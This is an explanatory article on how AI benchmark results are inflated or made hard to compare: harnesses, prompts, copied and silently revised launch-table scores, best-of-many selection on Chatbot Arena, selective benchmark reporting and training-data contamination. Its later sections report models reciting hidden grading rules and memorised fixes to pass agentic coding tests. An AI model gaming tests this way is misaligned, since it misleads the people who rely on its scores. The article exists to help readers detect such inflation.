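The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort level did. With the adapter and the effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. Differences within the adapter column are small enough to ignore, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapter run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, while the standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. The higher score is arguably more representative for a buyer in this case, because a customer who uses OpenAI's API with those features switched on should expect something closer to it.

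It is less suitable for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but not that the other two scores came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat.

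Astra's lead over Sol is very large in either harness, at 55 points in the standard one and roughly 62 with OpenAI's settings, although Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games. The mixed comparison puts the lead at 92 points. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is less certain. It is 32.5 points in the standard harness, but Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, and TNW mentions an Nvidia harness in which the model cleared every level. Both companies have harnesses to promote, and both may have given Opus 5 more help than the adapter gave Astra. Still, their results suggest that much of the gap between 99.9% and 30.2% comes from the software around the models.

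A harness can also contain so much human knowledge of a benchmark that the score no longer measures the model. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% in an unfamiliar game. This is why François Chollet distinguishes general-purpose settings from harnesses built for the test. He conceded to The Decoder that even general-purpose settings create "a potential parity issue" when each developer uses its own. One way to check a harness is to run it on tasks its designers have never seen.

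### Who wrote the prompt

A prompt can raise a score without any change to the model. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message with extra instructions, including to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI printed the message in a footnote. It said the message resembles part of the one in Codex, its coding product, and that it had not optimized the message for the test.

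This makes the score more realistic for a Codex user but harder to compare with other models' scores, because the footnote mentions only Astra and gives no score without the message. Even with the message, Astra did not come first. It scored 53.3% on the main version of the test, against 53.4% for Opus 5 and 53.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The number of prompts the developer tried is the most important thing to disclose. A team that tests ten prompts on the benchmark's own questions and keeps the best one gets the same upward bias as a team that keeps the best of several effort levels. The chosen wording may also suit those questions and little else. Tuning the prompt on separate questions avoids this. Publishing the full prompt, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath, also helps outsiders. In that prompt, Epoch AI tells the model which tools it has, that the conversation ends after a million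 tokens, and that it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

### Where rivals' scores come from

A launch table usually includes several companies' models, and the developer can either run the rivals' models itself or copy their scores from elsewhere. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 8 of the reports reran the comparison models under one setup. Türkoğlu classed 20 as mixed on rerunning and recorded no information for 10. Some or all of the comparison scores in 22 of the reports came from other reports.

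AI models read and coded the reports, and no human has checked their work yet. The two main coders agreed on about 85% of reports for rerunning and 82% for copying, and a third model settled the disagreements. The counts could therefore be off by a few reports, but correcting them probably wouldn't show that rerunning under one setup is the norm. The sample covers 2020 to 2026 and leaves out closed models such as Astra and Claude, so it can't show how common copying is in the most prominent launches.

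Copying a rival's published score is not necessarily worse than rerunning the test. The published score reflects settings that suit the rival's model, whereas a developer that reruns the test chooses the settings for both models and has little reason to look for the best harness for a competitor's. Rerunning does remove accidental differences in prompts and scoring. Mistral, for example, reran every comparison model in its report on Mistral 7B. With either method, readers need to know the source of each score.

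OpenAI's table for Astra mixed several methods, which its footnotes describe:

- On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered instead.
- On BenchCAD, a design test, Claude's scores reflect three modifications to the test, which Anthropic describes in its documentation for Fable 5.1.
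- On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark's authors produced Claude's score with the official settings. Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading in its own report.
- On ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores listed for Fable belong to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

With the last of these, OpenAI reported the results of a less restricted version of Anthropic's product as the product's own, which probably made it look better. The footnotes are good disclosure by the standards of the field, but they show that few rows in the table support a precise comparison between companies.

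### Whether the number has changed

A developer can change a score on its website without announcing it. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many pages, so a reader can compare the earliest copy of a launch post with the current one, including the rivals' columns and the footnotes. Forlini did this for Astra. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and then put it back up. It said it could not disclose its reasons for withdrawing the post, but that they had nothing to do with the scores. The first archived copy dates from 2:23 p.m. The table below combines Forlini's findings with OpenAI's page as it stood on September 5.

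| Test and model | First copy (%) | Changed to (%) | September 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
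| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results at "max" and "high" effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the result at the top effort setting with the best result at any setting.

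OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits, because all these settings tend to change in the last days before a launch.

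Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford benchmark researchers cited earlier, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can very quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also criticized Astra's system card, the model's technical document, for giving barely any details about the hallucination test. It omits even the number of questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

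Outsiders can convert FrontierMath scores into numbers of problems. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the test. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% therefore means it went from 36 correct answers to 32. Four problems is a plausible difference between two runs with different settings, although nearly ten points is more than the "few percentage points" OpenAI mentioned. Noise can explain why two runs differ, but not why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then went back. The post has no footnote about FrontierMath. A Chinese-language edition that OpenAI still had online on September 10 listed Fable 5 at 90.2%, one problem more than the 87.8% in the English edition.

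TNW concluded that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way", in OpenAI's favor. The temporary changes to the hallucination and FrontierMath scores fit that conclusion, because they made Astra look better by comparison. The temporary ExploitBench change made Astra look worse by raising the score of the model it was supposed to beat. The edits that lasted mostly helped Anthropic. Besides the two HealthBench scores, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores changed after the software company Vellum copied the announcement's table. Fable 5 rose from 42.0% to 44.5% and Opus 5 from 52.3% to 52.6%, while Astra gained 0.2 points. This looks more like a rushed launch than a plan to keep flattering numbers in place. The temporary numbers still mattered, because many readers and reporters first saw the table on launch day, when those numbers were online.

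To make such cases easier to judge, Chen suggested that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI eventually did something close to this for ExploitBench. It restored Sol's 5.5% and added a footnote explaining that the benchmark's limit of 300 turns had held the model back, and that Sol had reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

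## How to look for results that were left out

A developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result, or run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering ones. Medical researchers call the second practice selective outcome reporting. Rerunning tests and reading footnotes won't expose either kind of selective reporting.

### How much the best of several results adds

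Suppose a developer tests N variants of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score has a standard error of SE. If the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the score of variant i is

Xᵢ = μ + SE × Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variant with the luckiest draw gets the highest score. If the developer publishes only that score, the expected excess over the true score is

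SE × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)].

The expected maximum depends only on N. For two variants it is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger N, a computer can calculate it from the integral ∫ N z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The factor of 1.27 for six effort levels in the previous section comes from the same formula. The last column shows the excess on a test with a standard error of 5 points.

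| Variants tested | Expected maximum | Expected excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Ten variants add almost 8 points, but going from 50 to 100 adds little more than one.

The table includes 27 variants because Meta tested that many on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. On the Arena's rating scale, a model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. If a model faces equally strong opponents and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points therefore takes about 4,800 votes. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about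 22 points too high.

### What fresh votes remove

In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the highest measured score exceeds the average true score by

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)] × √(τ² + SE²),

and a share SE²/(τ² + SE²) of that excess is luck. With 27 variants, τ = 10 and SE = 5, the excess is about 22 points, of which 18 are real and 4 are luck.

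Now suppose that new users vote on the winning variant after its release. Their votes didn't affect which variant was chosen, so the new error is zero on average. The expected score drops by the 4 points that came from luck and keeps the 18 real points. The luck disappears completely only if the new votes replace the old ones. If the operator pools them and half the votes are new, half the luck remains.

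The 18 points fairly measure how much better the released model does with the Arena's voters. They are a weaker guide to anything else, because a developer that chooses among variants by Arena votes gets the one those voters like best. The customized Llama 4 model was an extreme case of this.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed study of this kind of selection, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined the leaderboard's history with data on about 2 million head-to-head Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate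 leaderboard for images.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that the study grew out of Cohere's experience there. LMArena, which also had a stake in the outcome, disputed several of the study's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that they were the same model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would typically end up 12 points apart. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that publishes only the better score benefits from this noise. The researchers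 also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives two incompatible results, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's plot showed the maximum of random numbers whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

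This objection is largely right. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, far more than chance produces after thousands of votes. LMArena's simulation of identical variants showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. But 3,000 votes is a favorable assumption. The errors on Cohere's two copies correspond to roughly 1,000 votes, and LMArena acknowledged that it had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 1,000 votes, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points.

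Singh and colleagues also accused LMArena of an "unstated policy" that favored a few developers. LMArena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four, but LMArena's number includes image models. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, so even if the option was open to everyone, developers had no clear way of knowing about it.

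### Who gets the data

A developer whose models appear in more battles sees more of the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of battles to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models combined 8.9%.

The number of private variants was one cause, and how often the Arena showed each model was another. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A developer that served its model through its own interface received every prompt, while one whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

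LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. LMArena's figure includes open-weight models, which the 8.8% leaves out. With them included, the researchers' own estimates add up to 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often and said it does so to improve users' experience.

To test how much Arena data might improve a model's results, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The win rate was 23.5% for the version trained without Arena data, 42.7% for the 30% version and 49.9% for the 70% version. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

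LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the 112% is not a gain on the Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment makes it plausible that the data help, but it doesn't show how many rating points they add.

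### What the Arena changed

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that LMArena's first public responses did not address the central complaint that developers could test dozens of variants and keep the weaker scores private. LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. That rule, which goes back to the March 2024 policy, exists because a public leaderboard is more useful if outsiders can use the models listed on it, but it also hides the other variants' scores. Willison wanted a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those that were never released.

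LMArena, since renamed Arena, did make some changes. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule it adopted on September 18, 2025, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is broader but vaguer. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" label until it has "enough" fresh votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

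Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant at any time. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the policy does neither. Many results could be hidden, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

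The policy also leaves open whether pre-release votes still count once the label is gone. If they do, the effect of any luck in those votes shrinks over time but never quite disappears. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

### Copies, and a rule that makes them useless

A developer can benefit from noise without private testing, by releasing several near-identical models and letting all of them appear on the leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy gets its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and the developer can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them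 submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

Adding a copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. In that case, a developer gains from adding another copy of any model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about.

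Small differences in rating matter because models' ratings are so close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the one in 20th place in only 58% of votes. That equals a lead of about 56 rating points, or 3 points per place, so an excess of 10 points would raise a model about three places.

They also simulated the effect, treating the Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true ones. With one extra copy, some models rose seven or more places. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise. Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which is the range of places a model could occupy given the uncertainty in the scores. Readers who check it are less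 likely to be misled when a model gains a few places by luck.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that they call You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models along with the models themselves. After the votes are in, the platform estimates scores as usual and then lowers some of them:

corrected score = the lowest estimated score among the model itself and all models that its developer ranked above it.

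For example, Cohere's two identical copies scored 1069 and 1052, so without the rule its best result is 1069. The rule requires Cohere to name a favorite in advance. If it names the copy that later scores 1069, its best result is still 1069, but if it names the other, the rule limits both copies to 1052. Cohere can't know which copy will score higher, so its best result averages about 1060, the same as if it had submitted one copy. The rule works even if the platform can't detect copies, which matters because a developer could disguise them with small changes.

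In the simulations, submitting extra copies of a model gained almost nothing under the rule, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. If developers rank their models correctly, the rankings also make the leaderboard more accurate, because they add information that the votes lack. The leaderboard was still more accurate when developers made moderate mistakes in their rankings, but not when the mistakes were large.

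The rule has two weaknesses. If a developer mistakenly ranks a weak model first, that model drags down the developer's better ones, no matter how many votes come in. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the correction only where the confidence intervals overlap. A developer may also have reason to rank dishonestly. For example, it might rank its open-weight model above a better closed one so that bad luck for the closed model can't hurt the open-weight model's chances on the open-weight leaderboard. Correcting each leaderboard separately would remove that incentive.

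More seriously, the analysis assumes all models arrive at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could submit a copy, check its score, and insert another copy above it in the ranking, repeating this until one did well. The analysis also leaves out private testing. Hays and colleagues argue that if the public score uses only fresh votes, private tests are harmless and even help developers rank their models. However, Arena's policy does not ask developers to rank their own models.

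### Which benchmarks a launch post includes

Most launch tables contain ordinary benchmarks, and the developer also chooses which of these to show. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores on any one benchmark has a standard error of 3.6 points, as in the GPQA Diamond example. If one developer runs 20 such benchmarks and publishes the five most favorable, its model will lead by an average of about 4.4 points in the table. An independent run would reproduce much of that lead, because it would use the same questions, which happened to favor that model.

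Baack and colleagues found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress.

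The numbers show that launch posts are a poor basis for comparing models. They are weaker evidence that developers hide bad results, because Baack and colleagues could count only published benchmarks. They also left out model cards and technical reports, where many of the missing scores may be. They had data from only one year, so they could not tell whether developers are becoming more selective.

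There are several innocent reasons for so much variety. The 139 releases include models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics test would be pointless. Models also gained new abilities. For example, all 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks released between 2023 and 2025 came out in 2025. Of all the benchmarks, 28.1% first appeared that year, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Developers had also wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. If no other developer used any of those, they would account for a quarter of the 146. A developer that uses its own benchmark needn't be hiding anything, but designing the test gives it another way to favor its own model.

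Saturation is also a good reason to drop a test. Once every leading model scores 97%, the test does little to show which is better. Readers can easily check this explanation by seeing whether the previous model and its rivals were already near the maximum. If the previous model scored 60%, saturation can't be why the test disappeared.

A developer might also say it dropped a benchmark because the questions were faulty. Baack and colleagues give some reason to doubt that developers often drop benchmarks over faulty questions. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark in launch announcements came after the report.

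### How to check a launch for missing benchmarks

The check takes an hour or two and doesn't require access to the model:

1. List every benchmark in the developer's previous release of the same kind of model. Include the model card and technical report, not only the announcement.
2. Add the benchmarks from rivals' latest comparable releases. Keep different versions of a test separate, since a developer may have replaced an old version with a harder one.
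3. Cross off everything that the new release reports anywhere. If a score is in the model card but not in the announcement, the developer chose not to advertise it but did not withhold it.
4. For each benchmark that remains, check whether it was near its maximum, too new to have been used, or irrelevant to this type of model.
5. Look for independent scores on the rest, from organizations such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and compare them with scores for the previous model and for rivals under the same settings.

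The most informative omission is a test that the developer reported for its previous release but not for the new one, because the developer already knew how to run it and had thought it worth publishing. Omitting a test that only rivals report means much less, since even AIME 2025 was missing from more than half of releases.

One missing benchmark proves little, but a pattern can be strong evidence. Imagine that a new model leads its main rival on nine of the ten benchmarks in its launch table, while independent runs put it ahead on only one of six that the developer left out. If the developer had picked its ten at random from the sixteen, a split at least this favorable would occur less than 1% of the time:

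(10 × 6 + 1) / 8,008 ≈ 0.8%.

Here 8,008 is the number of ways to choose ten benchmarks from sixteen, and 61 of those choices include at least nine of the ten on which the model leads. The true probability is somewhat higher because benchmarks come in related groups, and a developer that leaves out three coding tests may have made a single decision. The result also wouldn't show that the developer had seen the six missing scores. It may have skipped tests it expected to do badly on, which would mislead readers just as much.

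The equivalent check for a model on the Arena is to look for the "preliminary" label, the number of votes and the rank spread, and then to ask the developer how many variants it tested, since Arena does not publish that number. An outsider cannot find a benchmark that a developer ran internally if nobody has ever reported it for a comparable model.

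## How to test whether a model was trained on the questions

If a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, rerunning the benchmark won't reveal it, because the reported score and the rerun benefit equally.

Contamination can be accidental, or a developer can deliberately add the questions to the training data to raise the score. Training on the test task means training the model on material that resembles the questions in subject or format but doesn't include them. An independent run can't detect contamination or training on the test task.

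Suppose a model solves 60% of questions it has not seen and 98% of those it has, and 20% of the benchmark has leaked into its training data. If f is the leaked share, u the accuracy on unseen questions and l the accuracy on leaked ones, then

score = (1 − f) × u + f × l = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 98% = 67.6%.

The leak adds f × (l − u), or 7.6 points. The same leak would add only 1.6 points for a model that solves 90% of unseen questions, so contamination raises weak models' scores most and makes them look closer to strong ones.

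*Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of French and English models, including one deliberately trained on benchmark questions. That model matched the scores of leading models but did not drastically exceed them. The paper suggests that the rest of the training data kept it from simply memorizing the tests. Its scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of the training data, by up to 17 points on a test called CareQA, so training on leaked questions can also teach a model something about similar tests.

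Training on the test task can be systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to pick out similar documents from a much larger pool. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that such training is not malpractice and may be unavoidable, since developers have good reason to train models for the work they will do. But developers may do different amounts of it, and readers will then mistake the better-prepared model for the more capable one.

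### Searching the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Developers can do this with their own data, but outsiders can do it only if the data is public. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes using an OLMo model as a test case because anyone can check a verdict on it against its public training data.

A search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) used an AI model to reword all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while keeping the numbers and answers. A model trained on the reworded set would have seen every problem, but a search for the original wording could find nothing. A match can also be harmless. If a reading test quotes an encyclopedia article, the training data may contain the article but not the question.

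### Getting the model to recite the test

A tester without the training data can check whether a model produces test material that was not in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports this kind of test on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

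Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and once reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original. It also recited 34.6% of the main GPQA set, which includes GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's model recited 9.1% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

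That adjustment greatly overstates what ERNIE gained, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. The published figures also make it possible to work out ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining questions:

| Benchmark | Original score (%) | Leaked questions marked wrong (%) | Share leaked (%) | Accuracy on leaked questions (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
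|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 | 92.4 | 86.5 |

On GSM8K, the comparison suggests that the leak added about 5 points, not 74. On the other two tests, ERNIE did about as well on the remaining questions as on the leaked ones. Either these old benchmarks are so easy that the model could do well without the leak, or it was also trained on the remaining questions but didn't recite them. The experiment therefore proves that ERNIE was trained on the tests, but how much this inflated its scores remains uncertain.

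On agentic benchmarks, models sometimes recite rules found only in the hidden grading software. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites work by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) on Terminal-Bench, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 stated such rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the rule. This is strong evidence, because a model that had guessed the rule would have followed the edited instructions.

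*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that its own rerun found apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. An AI judge counted the cases, some of which may be good guesses. In one example, the model listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a Bach-style chorale, but those ranges are fairly standard.

A model that recites none of the questions may still have been trained on them. It may have learned from a question without being able to repeat it, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce long passages. Recitation doesn't prove that a model was trained on the questions, either. All four base models "recited" about 13–14% of WinoGrande, but that test consists of near-identical pairs of sentences, so a model can produce one sentence by slightly changing the other.

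Other methods look for subtler signs of memorization. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses one called CoDeC, which measures whether a model becomes less confident about a benchmark text after seeing other examples from the same benchmark. Such examples tend to lower confidence on memorized text and usually raise it on unfamiliar text. Across four small models, confidence fell on 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples, but it never fell on a version of the test with redefined arithmetic operators. The researchers conclude that memorization is the only remaining explanation. But examples would help any model learn the new operators, so confidence might have risen on that version even if the models had never seen GSM8K.

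### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model can't have seen questions that people wrote after its training ended. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones of the same kind, a likely cause is that it was trained on the older ones. This comparison needs a steady supply of new questions. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automated system that collects new software tasks, and SWE-bench-Live, which *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used as an extra test, adds tasks every month.

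Comparing a model's scores on older and newer tasks can miss small leaks. The *SWE-rebench* evaluation used 294 tasks. If half of them predated a model's training cut-off, and the model solved about half of all tasks, the gap between its scores on old and new tasks would have to exceed roughly 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. A gap may also appear because the newer tasks are harder. And because developers keep updating models after the main training run, the published cut-off date may be too early.

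Testers can avoid the difference in age by writing new questions that match the old ones, either individually or as a set. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI published in 2024. Its 1,000 problems matched GSM8K in the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the larger drops came from some versions of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, which is good evidence that the new problems were not much harder overall.

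Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger score drops on the new problems. The correlation was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization probably explains only some of the drop. *Excess Separability* points out that a model might also have overfit to GSM8K's style, or the new problems might be harder in a way the matching missed.

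MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), applies the same idea to coding agents. It takes 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%.

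These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but harder to interpret. Both models did worse, and without a model whose score held steady, the modified tasks may simply be harder. An added requirement also gives a model one more thing to get wrong. Even if the modified tasks are no harder, a drop doesn't show whether a model saw the original tasks or trained on very similar ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

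SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. In each problem, the model gets a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the developers addressed that request or report. Its solution has to pass tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems, with three developers reviewing each one, and OpenAI and its collaborators chose 500 that passed. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably been trained on the tasks, since the projects they came from are public.

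In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function with the exact name "get_annotation".
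- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time of 80.9%.

These flaws lower scores because correct solutions fail, but leaks raise scores and can help a model get past the flaws. A model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name the tests expect, while an equally skilled model that was never trained on the fix would have to guess it. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might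 have added a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't ask for.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over as many as 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 could see the original fix and tried to get the other model to reveal it. A second AI model graded the answers, a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples it published. All three models reproduced parts of known fixes or problem descriptions:

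- GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change for a login problem after seeing a short piece of the description.
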